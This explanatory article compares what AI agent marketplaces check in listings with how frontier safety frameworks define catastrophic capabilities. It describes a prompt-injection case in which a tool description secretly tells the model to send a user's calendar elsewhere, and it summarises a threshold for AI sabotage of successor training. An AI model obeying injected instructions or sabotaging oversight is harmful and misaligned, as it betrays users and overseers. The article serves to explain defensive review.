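# Why agent marketplaces check for security and content harms and not for catastrophic capabilities

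## Models, agents and the marketplaces that distribute them

An AI agent marketplace is a store, directory or registry where third parties offer AI agents, or parts for them, on conditions that the operator sets. Each agent or part is called a listing. Most of these marketplaces are recent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added a category for agents and agent tools to its existing software marketplace in July 2025 (AWS, 2025). Matt Yanchyshyn, the vice president responsible for that marketplace, later told the trade publication Channel Dive that the category held more than 2,700 listings. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the project behind the open-source agent OpenClaw also run marketplaces.

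Marketplace operators publish rules for what they accept, mainly covering malware, data handling, honest descriptions and prohibited content. The companies that develop the most advanced AI models publish separate rules about abilities that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage. Both sets of rules can apply to one agent, because an agent has several parts and different people are responsible for them.

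### How an agent carries out a request

Suppose an office worker types "move my meeting with Jane to next week and tell the others" into an AI application with access to her calendar and email.

The model is the component of an agent that turns a user's request into further text. The best-known model families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A model on its own has no access to a calendar or mailbox. If asked to move a meeting, it can write "Your meeting is now on Tuesday" without the meeting having moved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, makes this point with a flight-booking agent. The agent may report a booking, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

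The scaffold connects the model to the calendar. It is the software around the model that holds its instructions and memory, gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" more narrowly, for the instructions, the tool descriptions and the output format, and uses "harness" for the loop. Anthropic's engineers treat the two words as synonyms. The broad sense suits a discussion of marketplaces better, since whoever installs an agent gets both the instructions and the loop. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together.

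On the first pass of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the worker's request, some standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model returns a short piece of structured text naming a tool, list_events, and a range of dates. The scaffold runs that tool and adds the result to the text. On the second pass, the model's input includes the meeting and its invitees, and the model returns a call to another tool, suggest_time, with their email addresses. That tool returns the times when everyone is free. A third call moves the event and a fourth sends the message. The loop stops when the model returns ordinary text with no tool call, which the worker then reads.

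Even this small task requires most of what researchers mean by agency. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could change things outside the conversation.

The calendar tools come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is an open standard, created because developers had to build a separate connection for every new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Google runs such a server for its calendar. According to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, an agent can use it to read events, check availability, and create, update or delete entries, always with the permissions of the user it acts for. The tool names above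 come from Google's *MCP Reference*. Of the 30 agents in the survey, 20 support the protocol.

In the Model Context Protocol's published architecture, the application on the user's side is called the host. It opens a separate connection to each server, handles the user's consent, and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. Google's calendar server therefore receives a range of dates and some email addresses, but not the sentence the worker typed. This is good for her privacy, but it gives the server's operator little information for judging what a call is for, while the company that runs the host can read the whole exchange.

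A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a particular task. For example, a skill for notifying colleagues about a change to a meeting might include an employer's instructions to copy in the project lead and attach the old agenda. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, and an agent loads it in three stages. At startup, only the skill's name and one-line description go into the model's input. If a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions. It then follows them, running any bundled code if the task needs it. Anthropic developed the format and, according to a note added to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), released it as an open standard in December of that year.

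A plugin is a bundle that people install in one step. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Plugin architecture*, a plugin can hold skills, an MCP server or both, as well as hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points while the agent works. OpenAI advises developers to publish skills alone when instructions and the agent's existing tools are enough for the job, and to add a server when the plugin must connect to an outside service. A plugin for the office worker might combine a calendar server with a skill for writing the notice.

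Companies use different names for agent extensions. Anthropic lists MCP servers as "connectors", while OpenAI calls a link to an outside service an "app". OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, its earlier format for user-made assistants, and steering their makers towards plugins. There are two ways to extend an agent. A server gives the agent access to something it could not reach before, and written instructions show it how to use what it already has. A script inside a skill can do some of both.

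### Who controls which part

The model developer decides what the model learns and which requests it should refuse, and sets the usage policy, which governs what customers may do with it. Few companies develop the models that agents use. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only the frontier developers and some Chinese companies use their own models. Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose among models from several providers, so the same agent may run on Claude for one customer and Gemini for another. A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives up most of its control over it.

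A listing's author controls its code, its instructions and the description that buyers read. How long that control lasts depends on the kind of listing. An author who runs an MCP server on their own machines can change its behaviour at any time, which OpenAI presents to developers as an advantage. A skill's text, however, can be fixed. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that every publication on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, creates a version that nobody can alter afterwards. Someone who reviews a fixed skill has therefore seen the instructions that users will get, whereas a reviewer of a remote server has seen only how it behaved that day.

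The marketplace operator controls admission, labels, ranking and removal. Ranking matters more for agents than in an ordinary shop because an application can suggest a listing in the middle of a task. For example, any connector in Anthropic's directory can appear as a suggestion in a conversation when it is relevant to what the user is doing.

The last party is the organisation that installs the listing, or the individual user if there is no organisation. According to OpenAI's customer help page, *Plugins in ChatGPT*, an administrator can offer a plugin for members to install, install it automatically for a given role, or disable it. The administrator separately decides what the connected apps may read and do. In Enterprise workspaces, members can use plugins by default but cannot upload them or create ones with MCP servers until an administrator allows it. OpenAI reviews some plugins for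 quality, reliability and usefulness and marks them with a "Verified" badge, but it warns customers that the badge does not replace their own privacy, security or vendor review.

Who supplies the scaffold depends on the listing. The author of a complete agent supplies its scaffold, while a skill or an MCP server relies on the scaffold of the application that loads it. Products such as HubSpot's Breeze fall in between. Breeze lets a business build agents by filling in templates, with OpenAI supplying the models, HubSpot the orchestration, and the customer the configuration. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of the platform and the business, in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution.

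One company can also hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops the GPT models, builds ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex around them, and runs the plugin directory that both use. Anthropic does the same with Claude, Claude Code and its Connectors Directory. Google develops Gemini, sells other companies' agents through its cloud marketplace, and writes the calendar server, which works with Claude and Google's own applications. So if the office worker uses Claude, the model and the scaffold come from Anthropic, and the tool that moves her meeting comes from Google, a competitor.

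Whether a marketplace operator also develops the model affects how much it knows about that model. When a user adds a connector to Claude, Anthropic knows which model will use it and what safeguards that model has. An operator that sells finished agents from many vendors may know neither.

### Three kinds of marketplace

In a curated directory, the operator chooses what to list for its own products. Anthropic's Connectors Directory, for example, is a single catalogue for the Claude apps and Claude Code. Anyone on a paid plan can submit a server, subject to some conditions for organisations, and Anthropic reviews it against a published policy. The directory distinguishes verified connectors from community connectors, with the caution that "Verification isn't a security audit." Users can also add custom connectors that are not listed, and these run on the same infrastructure. A listing gives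 a server visibility and a label, and Anthropic can refuse both without preventing Claude from connecting to the server.

Businesses buy agents on commercial cloud marketplaces much as they buy other software. Google Cloud lets vendors offer an agent as a hosted service, as a packaged application that customers run themselves, or together with consulting work. The agent may use any framework and run on any infrastructure. If it uses Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, the vendor also supplies an "Agent Card", a file that describes what the agent can do. Google reviews the parts of the listing, including the price, and then validates and tests the product before the vendor can make it public. According to its guide *AI agent products*, AWS also includes knowledge bases and guardrails in its marketplace's agent category. Guardrails are security and compliance controls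 for other people's AI systems.

An open registry accepts submissions first and polices them mostly afterwards. OpenClaw's overview of its registry, *ClawHub*, describes it as "open by default", and anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload a skill or plugin. Automated checks run on what they publish, and a failed check can keep a release out of public view. After that, the registry depends on reports from signed-in users and on moderators, who can hide a listing or ban its author. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub also measures signs of abuse daily and warns publishers whose signals cross a threshold. If the signals are still too high after a deadline, it may automatically act against the account without further review.

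These three kinds supply one another. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened its official registry in preview as a common source for others to build on. Authors enter their own descriptions, maintainers remove spam, malicious code and impersonation after the fact, and companies can draw on the catalogue for stricter marketplaces of their own. Workspace administrators at OpenAI's customers can also import a private catalogue of plugins from GitHub, which in effect makes the employer a marketplace operator. Although the official registry is more open than Anthropic's curated directory, it is stricter in one respect, since the project asks authors to prove that they own their internet domain and Anthropic does not.

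### Two sets of rules for one agent

A listing review is the set of checks a marketplace makes before or after it accepts a listing. These checks assess whether the listed item is honestly described, is safe to install, and has a purpose the operator allows.

A frontier framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it does when it finds one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks apply to models and mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts or improves itself without human control.

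Company reporting shows the same split. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish documents on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, while the makers of enterprise platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security. Only four of the 30 agents surveyed had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The survey uses public information up to the end of 2025. It leaves out small and specialised agents, which probably make up much of what marketplaces list, so it is better evidence about large products than about smaller ones.

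The paper finds that many agents run on a few models, so evaluators can concentrate on those. But it also argues that behaviour critical to safety comes from planning, tools and memory as well as the model, and it warns of "accountability diffusion", a chain of companies in which nobody clearly bears responsibility. The office worker's agent doesn't raise this worry, because moving a meeting is harmless whichever parts do it. Developers examine the model and marketplaces examine the listing. People disagree about whether combining a model with more dangerous tools and instructions could produce a catastrophic capability that both checks miss.

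## What agent marketplaces check before they accept a listing

A marketplace operator can examine a listing's description, its code, its behaviour when it runs, and its publisher's identity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS, Google and OpenClaw all publish criteria that cover some of these. None of the six publishes a test of whether a listing would give an agent a catastrophic capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI and Anthropic do forbid listings that help people make weapons or attack computer systems. Those rules govern what people may use a listing for, and a reviewer can apply them without measuring what an agent can do.

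### Plugins for ChatGPT and connectors for Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic review listings for their own assistants, and a large part of both reviews concerns the text that the model reads. In the office worker's case, the scaffold put a description of every calendar tool into the model's input, and the model used those descriptions to choose among the tools. A tool's author could misuse this by adding an instruction to the description of the tool that finds free times, telling the model to send the user's whole calendar to an outside address. The worker would never see that instruction, but the model would, and it might obey. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone places text where a model will read it in order to make the model act against the user's wishes.

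OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, as of 7 November 2026, prohibit descriptions that look for secrets, override the platform's safeguards or conceal what a plugin does, even if the instructions are encoded. They also bar authors from telling the model to prefer their plugin over a competitor's. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy, in its 6 August 2026 version, also bans hidden and encoded instructions, along with any text that directs Claude to fetch instructions from an outside source. Without the ban on fetching, an author could submit a harmless description for review and supply different instructions afterwards.

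Both companies require a tool's description to match what the tool does. They also require authors to mark which tools only read information and which can delete or overwrite it. According to Anthropic's checklist for connector authors (23 November 2026), Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one. If an author wrongly marked a calendar tool as read-only, Claude could delete the worker's meetings without asking. OpenAI also requires a mark for tools that reach open-ended destinations such as the public web, and it warns authors that the marks do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations.

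Reviewers can only judge the operations they can see, so both companies restrict tools that do many things at once. Anthropic rejects a single tool that can both read and change data, even if its description explains which operations are safe. OpenAI does not allow general-purpose tools that could let the model reach operations the author did not expose for review. Anthropic still accepts tools that take free-form queries if the description names the outside service or links to its documentation. The reviewer then knows which service the tool reaches, but not every request a model might send to it.

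Marketplaces have detailed rules on personal data. OpenAI requires a published privacy policy and bars plugins from collecting payment-card data, health records, government identity numbers, and passwords or other credentials. A tool may ask for a short statement of the user's intent when it needs one, but not for the whole conversation. Anthropic limits listings to the data their function requires and keeps them out of Claude's memory, the user's chat history, and uploaded files. Together with the separation that the Model Context Protocol already imposes, these limits leave a listing's author with little information that would reveal a user's dangerous purpose.

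Commerce rules are stricter than in an ordinary app store. OpenAI lets plugins sell only physical goods and bars them from transferring money or making investment trades. Anthropic does not accept listings that move money, carry advertising, or use AI models to generate images, video or audio. It exempts design aids such as charts and can permit other exceptions in writing.

Reviewers can also run the tools. Both companies ask authors for a test account with sample data, and OpenAI rejects a plugin if logging in to that account requires an extra step such as a second code. Anthropic fails a server if one of its tools answers a valid request with an unexplained error, or returns a full database when the user asked for a summary. These tests show whether a tool does what its author promises, but they aren't designed to find out what a capable model could achieve with it.

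OpenAI accepts submissions only from verified individuals and organisations. Anthropic asks for verified contact details and requires developers to verify that they own or control the domains their software connects to. However, its submission checklist includes test credentials and public documentation but no proof of ownership.

Software does part of the reviewing at both companies. OpenAI automatically scans skills against its security, privacy and usage policies. Its automated review also flags doubtful labels on tools, and authors can appeal those flags. Web pages embedded in a plugin can lead to additional review, and OpenAI may reject the plugin if it cannot assess those pages. It can also remove an approved plugin if it later finds a violation.

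### Community and Verified connectors

Anthropic has two levels of review for connectors. When a developer submits a connector, software scans it for compliance with the directory policy, and by default it is then listed as a Community connector. An automatic process later picks out connectors that look highly useful to Claude users, and Anthropic may move these to a slower review in which staff run a functional test of each tool. Connectors that pass get the Verified label, which developers cannot apply for.

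Anthropic's published reason for examining a listing more closely is therefore usefulness, and it doesn't mention risk. A connector to specialised laboratory equipment might have a few hundred potential users, so on this criterion it could remain a Community connector however sensitive its tools were. Anthropic may well have other, unpublished reasons for a closer look, but developers and users can't tell from the published criteria.

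According to the 22 November 2026 version of Anthropic's guide to the labels, Verified means that Anthropic staff tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and that the connector met the directory policy at the time. Verification is not a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform. Anthropic screens Community connectors but does not review them in depth, and Claude shows a reminder of this before the user connects.

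After a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. The main difference is that only Verified listings can show embedded websites inside Claude.

Under either label, the developer can change the server's tools after the review, so users may get tools that no reviewer has seen. Anthropic also conducts ongoing reviews and requires listings to stay compliant, but it publishes no schedule for rechecking them. It advises users to watch for unexpected changes.

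### Microsoft's check of an agent's instructions

Microsoft's validation for Copilot agents focuses only on text. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the company's AI assistant for office work, and a "declarative agent" is a customised version of it. The agent's maker writes a name, a description and a set of instructions, and Copilot supplies the rest of the scaffold.

Microsoft describes this check, which it calls responsible AI validation, in a page dated 31 March 2026. It runs when a maker publishes an agent, and also when a maker sideloads one, which means installing it directly without going through a store. An agent can fail on four grounds:

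- It encourages harmful actions, which include hate, violence, self-harm and illegal acts such as terrorism or hacking.
- It provokes arguments, for instance through hostile content or an intention to mislead.
- It tries to bypass guidelines or manipulate the model.
- It violates copyright.

Microsoft illustrates the first ground with a fictional travel assistant, CityRanker. Its instructions tell it to rank cities by culture, economy, safety and environment, to make users dislike the low-ranked ones, and to recommend joining the violent or extremist groups that some cities are known for. Microsoft refuses to create the agent because it "might encourage harmful actions". The maker can then edit the text and try again.

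This example is easy to catch because the harmful purpose is written into the instructions. A maker with the same purpose but a blander description would be harder to stop at publication. Microsoft also runs separately documented checks each time Copilot processes a user's prompt, when there is a real request to examine. It can do this because it operates both the assistant and the publishing process. OpenAI and Anthropic also operate both, but a marketplace that sells finished agents from many vendors does not.

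### Finished agents on AWS and Google Cloud

AWS and Google sell agents to businesses alongside other software, and many of their criteria would apply equally to an accounting package. For products that the seller hosts, AWS reviews the product and its description at submission and keeps checking for compliance afterwards. Its guidelines of 25 May 2026 require at least one price above zero, all billing through the marketplace, and a working way for customers to create an account and get help. Sellers may not collect a customer's card or bank details. If a product needs access to the customer's AWS account, the seller may request only the permissions the product needs. If a product stops complying, AWS can close it to new subscribers.

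AWS added security policies for hosted products on 30 April 2026, according to its *Document history*, a log of changes to its seller guide. The policies cover data protection, vulnerability management and incident response. An earlier version of AWS's *SaaS product integration checklist*, from September 2025, already covered security, but it relied on sellers' own confirmation that they encrypt private data, keep logs and practise responding to incidents.

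AWS examines code more directly when a seller's software runs in the buyer's account. The seller must run container images, which are packaged applications, through an AWS scanner, and the scanner must find no critical vulnerabilities. Machine images, which are copies of a whole computer system, must also pass a scan. AWS's August 2026 checklist for them prohibits known vulnerabilities, malware, viruses and passwords left in the code. AWS also scans published images regularly and, according to its guidance for sellers, works with them to fix what it finds.

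The requirements for agents themselves mostly concern technical compatibility. To list an agent for Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosting service for agents, a vendor must supply a container that responds to a health check and accepts requests at a set address. AWS suggests testing the agent locally with the prompt "Hello world!" before submitting it. The submission consists of the container, documentation, usage examples, support contacts and prices. In the 8 August 2026 version of the requirements, AWS does not ask which model the agent uses or what safeguards that model has.

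One entry in AWS's change log does concern what an agent can do. In October 2025 AWS added a note about confirming that listed agents use reasoning models and "demonstrate autonomous capabilities", probably to keep ordinary software out of the agent category. AWS requires autonomy of products in that category, while frontier frameworks treat certain levels of it as a hazard.

AWS also checks sellers' identities through a "know your customer" process, like those banks use. It added a step to this process in May 2024.

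Google relies on similar business checks. A vendor has to join Google's partner network, accept a vendor agreement and have a product that is ready for use. Google Cloud's seller's guide of 25 June 2026 also requires that products contain no known vulnerabilities and that vendors host them primarily on Google Cloud. The hosting rule is stricter than the one on Google Cloud's separate page on agents, which allows vendors to run agents elsewhere. Google's Partner Engineering team reviews the listing details in about two to five days, and a vendor who changes them after submission has to restart the review.

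The form for those details shows how little a marketplace may need to know about the model. Google requires vendors to state the industry and business function an agent serves, because customers search by them. Google Cloud's instructions of 28 May 2026 make it optional to name the underlying model or fill in the fields for the agent's security features and compliance certificates. A vendor can therefore complete this part of the listing without telling Google or its customers whether the agent runs on a closely tested frontier model or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

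Google applies a stricter rule to agents that appear in Gemini Enterprise, its AI application for businesses. These agents must use Gemini or a third-party model that the vendor deploys through Google's own platform. The seller's guide gives no reason for the rule, and the motive could be commercial. The rule also affects safety, because Google serves the model behind every such agent and can therefore identify the model and apply safeguards to it.

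### ClawHub's scan and its list of banned content

ClawHub, OpenClaw's open registry, accepts skills from almost anyone, so it depends heavily on automatic scanning. After attackers had targeted AI agent platforms, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to examine every skill that people publish. OpenClaw describes the procedure step by step:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a single archive, together with information about the publisher and the version history. It uses the same compression and timestamp settings each time, so identical contents produce identical archives.
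2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the archive, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the files changes the hash.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed that archive, ClawHub gets the verdict immediately.
4. If there is no verdict, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan.
5. A VirusTotal feature called Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, analyses the contents and returns a verdict.

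The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub automatically approves skills with a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. Rescanning is useful even when a skill's text cannot change, because the text may send the agent to a web address whose contents can change. OpenClaw's moderation guide adds its own audit labels, which range from Pass through Review and Warn to Malicious. OpenClaw also lets users report listings with misleading descriptions or undeclared permissions.

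The scan looks for code that would harm whoever installs the skill. OpenClaw has separate rules for what a skill may be used for. Its *Acceptable Usage*, dated 22 June 2026, listed eight kinds of banned content: unauthorised access to systems, platform abuse, fraud, invasion of privacy, impersonation, explicit sexual content, hidden or unsafe installation requirements, and infringement of rights. None of them covered weapons, explosives, or biological or chemical harm.

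ClawHub's list of prohibited content names fake reviews and face-swapping tools but doesn't mention pathogens. A moderator could still reasonably reject a skill for making a weapon under ClawHub's general rule against content whose main purpose is abuse.

OpenClaw judges a skill partly by its context. It accepts security tools that support authorised, defensive work but rejects skills on the same subject that are packaged for abuse. If the abuse is obvious, it reserves the right to act without warning.

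### The six sets of criteria compared

In the table, "not stated" means the operator's published criteria do not address the point. An operator may also run unpublished checks or set further conditions in its contracts with sellers. Microsoft's column covers only the responsible AI validation, since the company sets its store and certification rules elsewhere.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud | OpenClaw (ClawHub) |
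|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Privacy policy; minimum data; no card, health or password data | Privacy policy; minimum data; no access to memory or chat history | Not stated on this page | No collection of payment details; data-protection policy | Not stated | Bans covert monitoring and use of leaked data |
| Malware | Bans malware; scans skills | Bans malware through its usage policy | Not stated on this page | Scans machine images and containers | No known vulnerabilities; malware not stated | VirusTotal scan of every skill |
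| Prompt injection | Bans text that overrides safeguards or hides behaviour | Bans hidden instructions and interference with other tools | Bans attempts to manipulate the model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Accurate tool descriptions | Must match behaviour | Must match behaviour | Not stated on this page | Reviews product descriptions; tools not stated | Reviews product details; tools not stated | Bans misleading metadata |
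| Prohibited content | Long list of goods and services; suitable for ages 13–17 | Usage policy; no AI-generated images, video or audio | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, illegal acts | Not stated | Not stated | Eight categories |
| Commerce | Physical goods only; no money transfers | No financial transactions or advertising | Not stated on this page | Billing through the marketplace | Google approves the pricing model | Bans payment tools without clear human approval |
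| Publisher identity | Verified person or organisation | Verified contact details | Not stated on this page | "Know your customer" check | Partner-network membership and vendor agreement | GitHub account of a minimum age |
| Weapons or biological harm | Bans sale of firearms and explosives; usage policies apply | Usage policy bans both | Bans encouraging terrorism; weapons and biology not stated on this page | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (June 2026) |
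| Test of dangerous capability | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated on this page | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Companies that build their assistant's own model have the most extensive rules about content and about text that could manipulate the model. Cloud marketplaces pay more attention to vulnerabilities, billing and the seller's standing. This fits the risks each operator faces. A bad plugin causes problems inside ChatGPT, while a bad agent on a cloud marketplace is mainly a faulty product from a named vendor.

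### Weapons and cyberattack in the usage policies

The entries on weapons for OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a second document, each company's usage policy. Both companies require listings to comply with their policy and bar listings that help others violate it.

The 26 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits work on "biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons" from design to deployment. It also prohibits altering biological or chemical agents to make them more lethal, more transmissible or harder to detect. It bans malware, unauthorised access, and automated tools "designed to compromise multiple systems at scale without authorization". These prohibited uses are close to the harms that frontier frameworks address. On paper, Anthropic's directory therefore excludes a connector meant to help someone develop a pathogen as a weapon, even though the directory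 policy itself never mentions biology.

OpenAI's plugin guidelines work in a similar way. They incorporate usage policies that prohibit weapons development and malicious hacking, and they add a list of goods and services that plugins may not sell or promote. The list includes firearms, explosives, bomb-making materials, ransomware, and even pepper spray and fireworks. It mainly covers goods a shop might sell and contains no pathogens or chemical weapons, so the usage policies have to cover the rest.

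Anthropic's usage policy also contains rules for physical equipment, which the directory policy requires listings to follow. If a model controls the release, mixing or dispensing of hazardous chemical or biological materials without human approval of each step, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must also enforce the operating limits. Anthropic exempts laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments. The rules would apply to a connector that let Claude operate a dispenser of dangerous reagents. Of all the rules in the six sets of criteria, these come closest to limiting what an agent may do in a laboratory.

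Checking a listing against a ban on weapons work doesn't measure whether it gives an agent a dangerous ability. A reviewer can apply the ban by reading the description, trying the tools and asking what the listing is for. To find out whether it adds a dangerous ability, the reviewer would need to compare how well the agent does on a dangerous task with and without the listing. For example, a connector to legitimate protein design software could have an honest description, a privacy policy, a working test account and a stated purpose that violates no rule. Criteria like those now published give a reviewer no reason to ask what a strong model could do with it.

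Anthropic also enforces its bans outside the listing review. Its Safeguards Team monitors how people use its models and can warn users, slow them down or close their accounts. Real-time safeguards can also block particular outputs. Because some legitimate researchers need help in restricted areas, Anthropic runs cybersecurity and life sciences programmes where verified users can apply for adjusted safeguards. These measures apply to anyone who uses the model, wherever their tools come from. Someone who runs a ClawHub skill on Claude has to follow Anthropic's usage policy, even though OpenClaw's own list doesn't mention weapons.

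### Connectors that the directory does not list

Anyone who has a server's web address can add it to Claude as a custom connector, and Anthropic does not review custom connectors. A developer whose submission fails can therefore still give the address to users directly.

This limits what any listing review could achieve, even one that tested for dangerous capabilities. A careful review would mean fewer people come across a risky connector, which matters if the likely misuser is someone browsing the directory. It would do much less about someone who already knows what to look for, though Anthropic's usage policy and monitoring still cover that person because the requests go through Claude either way.

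Microsoft, by contrast, also validates agents that makers sideload, so a Copilot agent that never reaches a store goes through the same check of its instructions as a published one.

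## What frontier frameworks mean by a catastrophic capability

A reviewer would need to know what counts as a catastrophic capability before testing whether a listing adds one. Marketplace rules don't define the term, but frontier frameworks do, because developers have to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. The frameworks that apply to the models behind most agents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

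All three companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's reason was that its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement yet.

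At least twelve developers have published policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The list includes Amazon and Microsoft, so five of the six marketplace operators whose criteria appear above, all except OpenClaw, belong to companies with a frontier framework. Most of these operators therefore already have staff somewhere in the company who test models, though not listings, for catastrophic capabilities.

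### How severe the harm has to be

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It is more specific about new biological and chemical weapons, where it means events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind refers to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and gives no figure in its statement of purpose.

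These thresholds are far above nearly all the harms a marketplace reviewer looks for. If a malicious skill stole $5,000 from each of 10,000 people, it would be a very serious failure for a marketplace, but the $50 million total would be less than a thousandth of the damage in OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI doesn't track every capability that could do damage on that scale either. A capability has to meet five criteria:

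1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. The harm would be severe in the sense above.
4. The harm is "net new", which means that the same people could not have caused it, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

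The fourth criterion excludes most of what malware scanners find, since criminals had password stealers and ransomware long before 2021. Automated attacks on a scale no criminal group could previously staff would meet the criterion.

### The thresholds

A capability threshold is the level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the table lists those from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

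| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected tools without a person | First: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Second: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
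| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of important flaws. Critical: does so with unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems, or devises new attack strategies from a general goal | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI |

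Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a further kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains, according to an April 2026 addition to the company's announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company also merged its category for AI research with the one for misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

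OpenAI and Anthropic both treat known and new biological and chemical weapons separately. With known weapons, the main concern is that a model that helps novices would increase how many people could attempt an attack. With new weapons, the concern is how severe a single attack could be. Anthropic's second threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

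Both companies compare the help a model gives with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High level is relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's second threshold is relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, small gains could add up to a large increase in danger without any one model reaching the threshold.

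The frameworks disagree most about cyberattack. OpenAI has a detailed scale that ends with a model finding and exploiting "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, across many well-protected systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, although the company bans malware and unauthorised access in its usage policy and describes the scaling policy as only one part of its approach to safety. A marketplace could therefore borrow a standard for dangerous hacking ability from OpenAI's framework but not from Anthropic's.

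Autonomy is harder to divide into levels. In 2025, OpenAI split its single autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with thresholds. The abilities to carry out a long attack without direction, and to survive and acquire resources independently, became "research categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on an AI system's access as well as its abilities. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it can reach sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for goal-directed action and subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in government. Of the thresholds in these frameworks,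 this one comes closest to treating an agent's connections as part of the danger.

### What "doubling the pace of AI progress" means

Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and July 2026. The current version can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.

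Improvements in AI multiply, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, giving a ninefold "effective scaleup". At twice that rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

A doubling counts only if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and continuing the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. In July Anthropic added that it would not count a case where AI tools sped up research but overall progress stayed level or slowed, for example because other sources of progress were running out.

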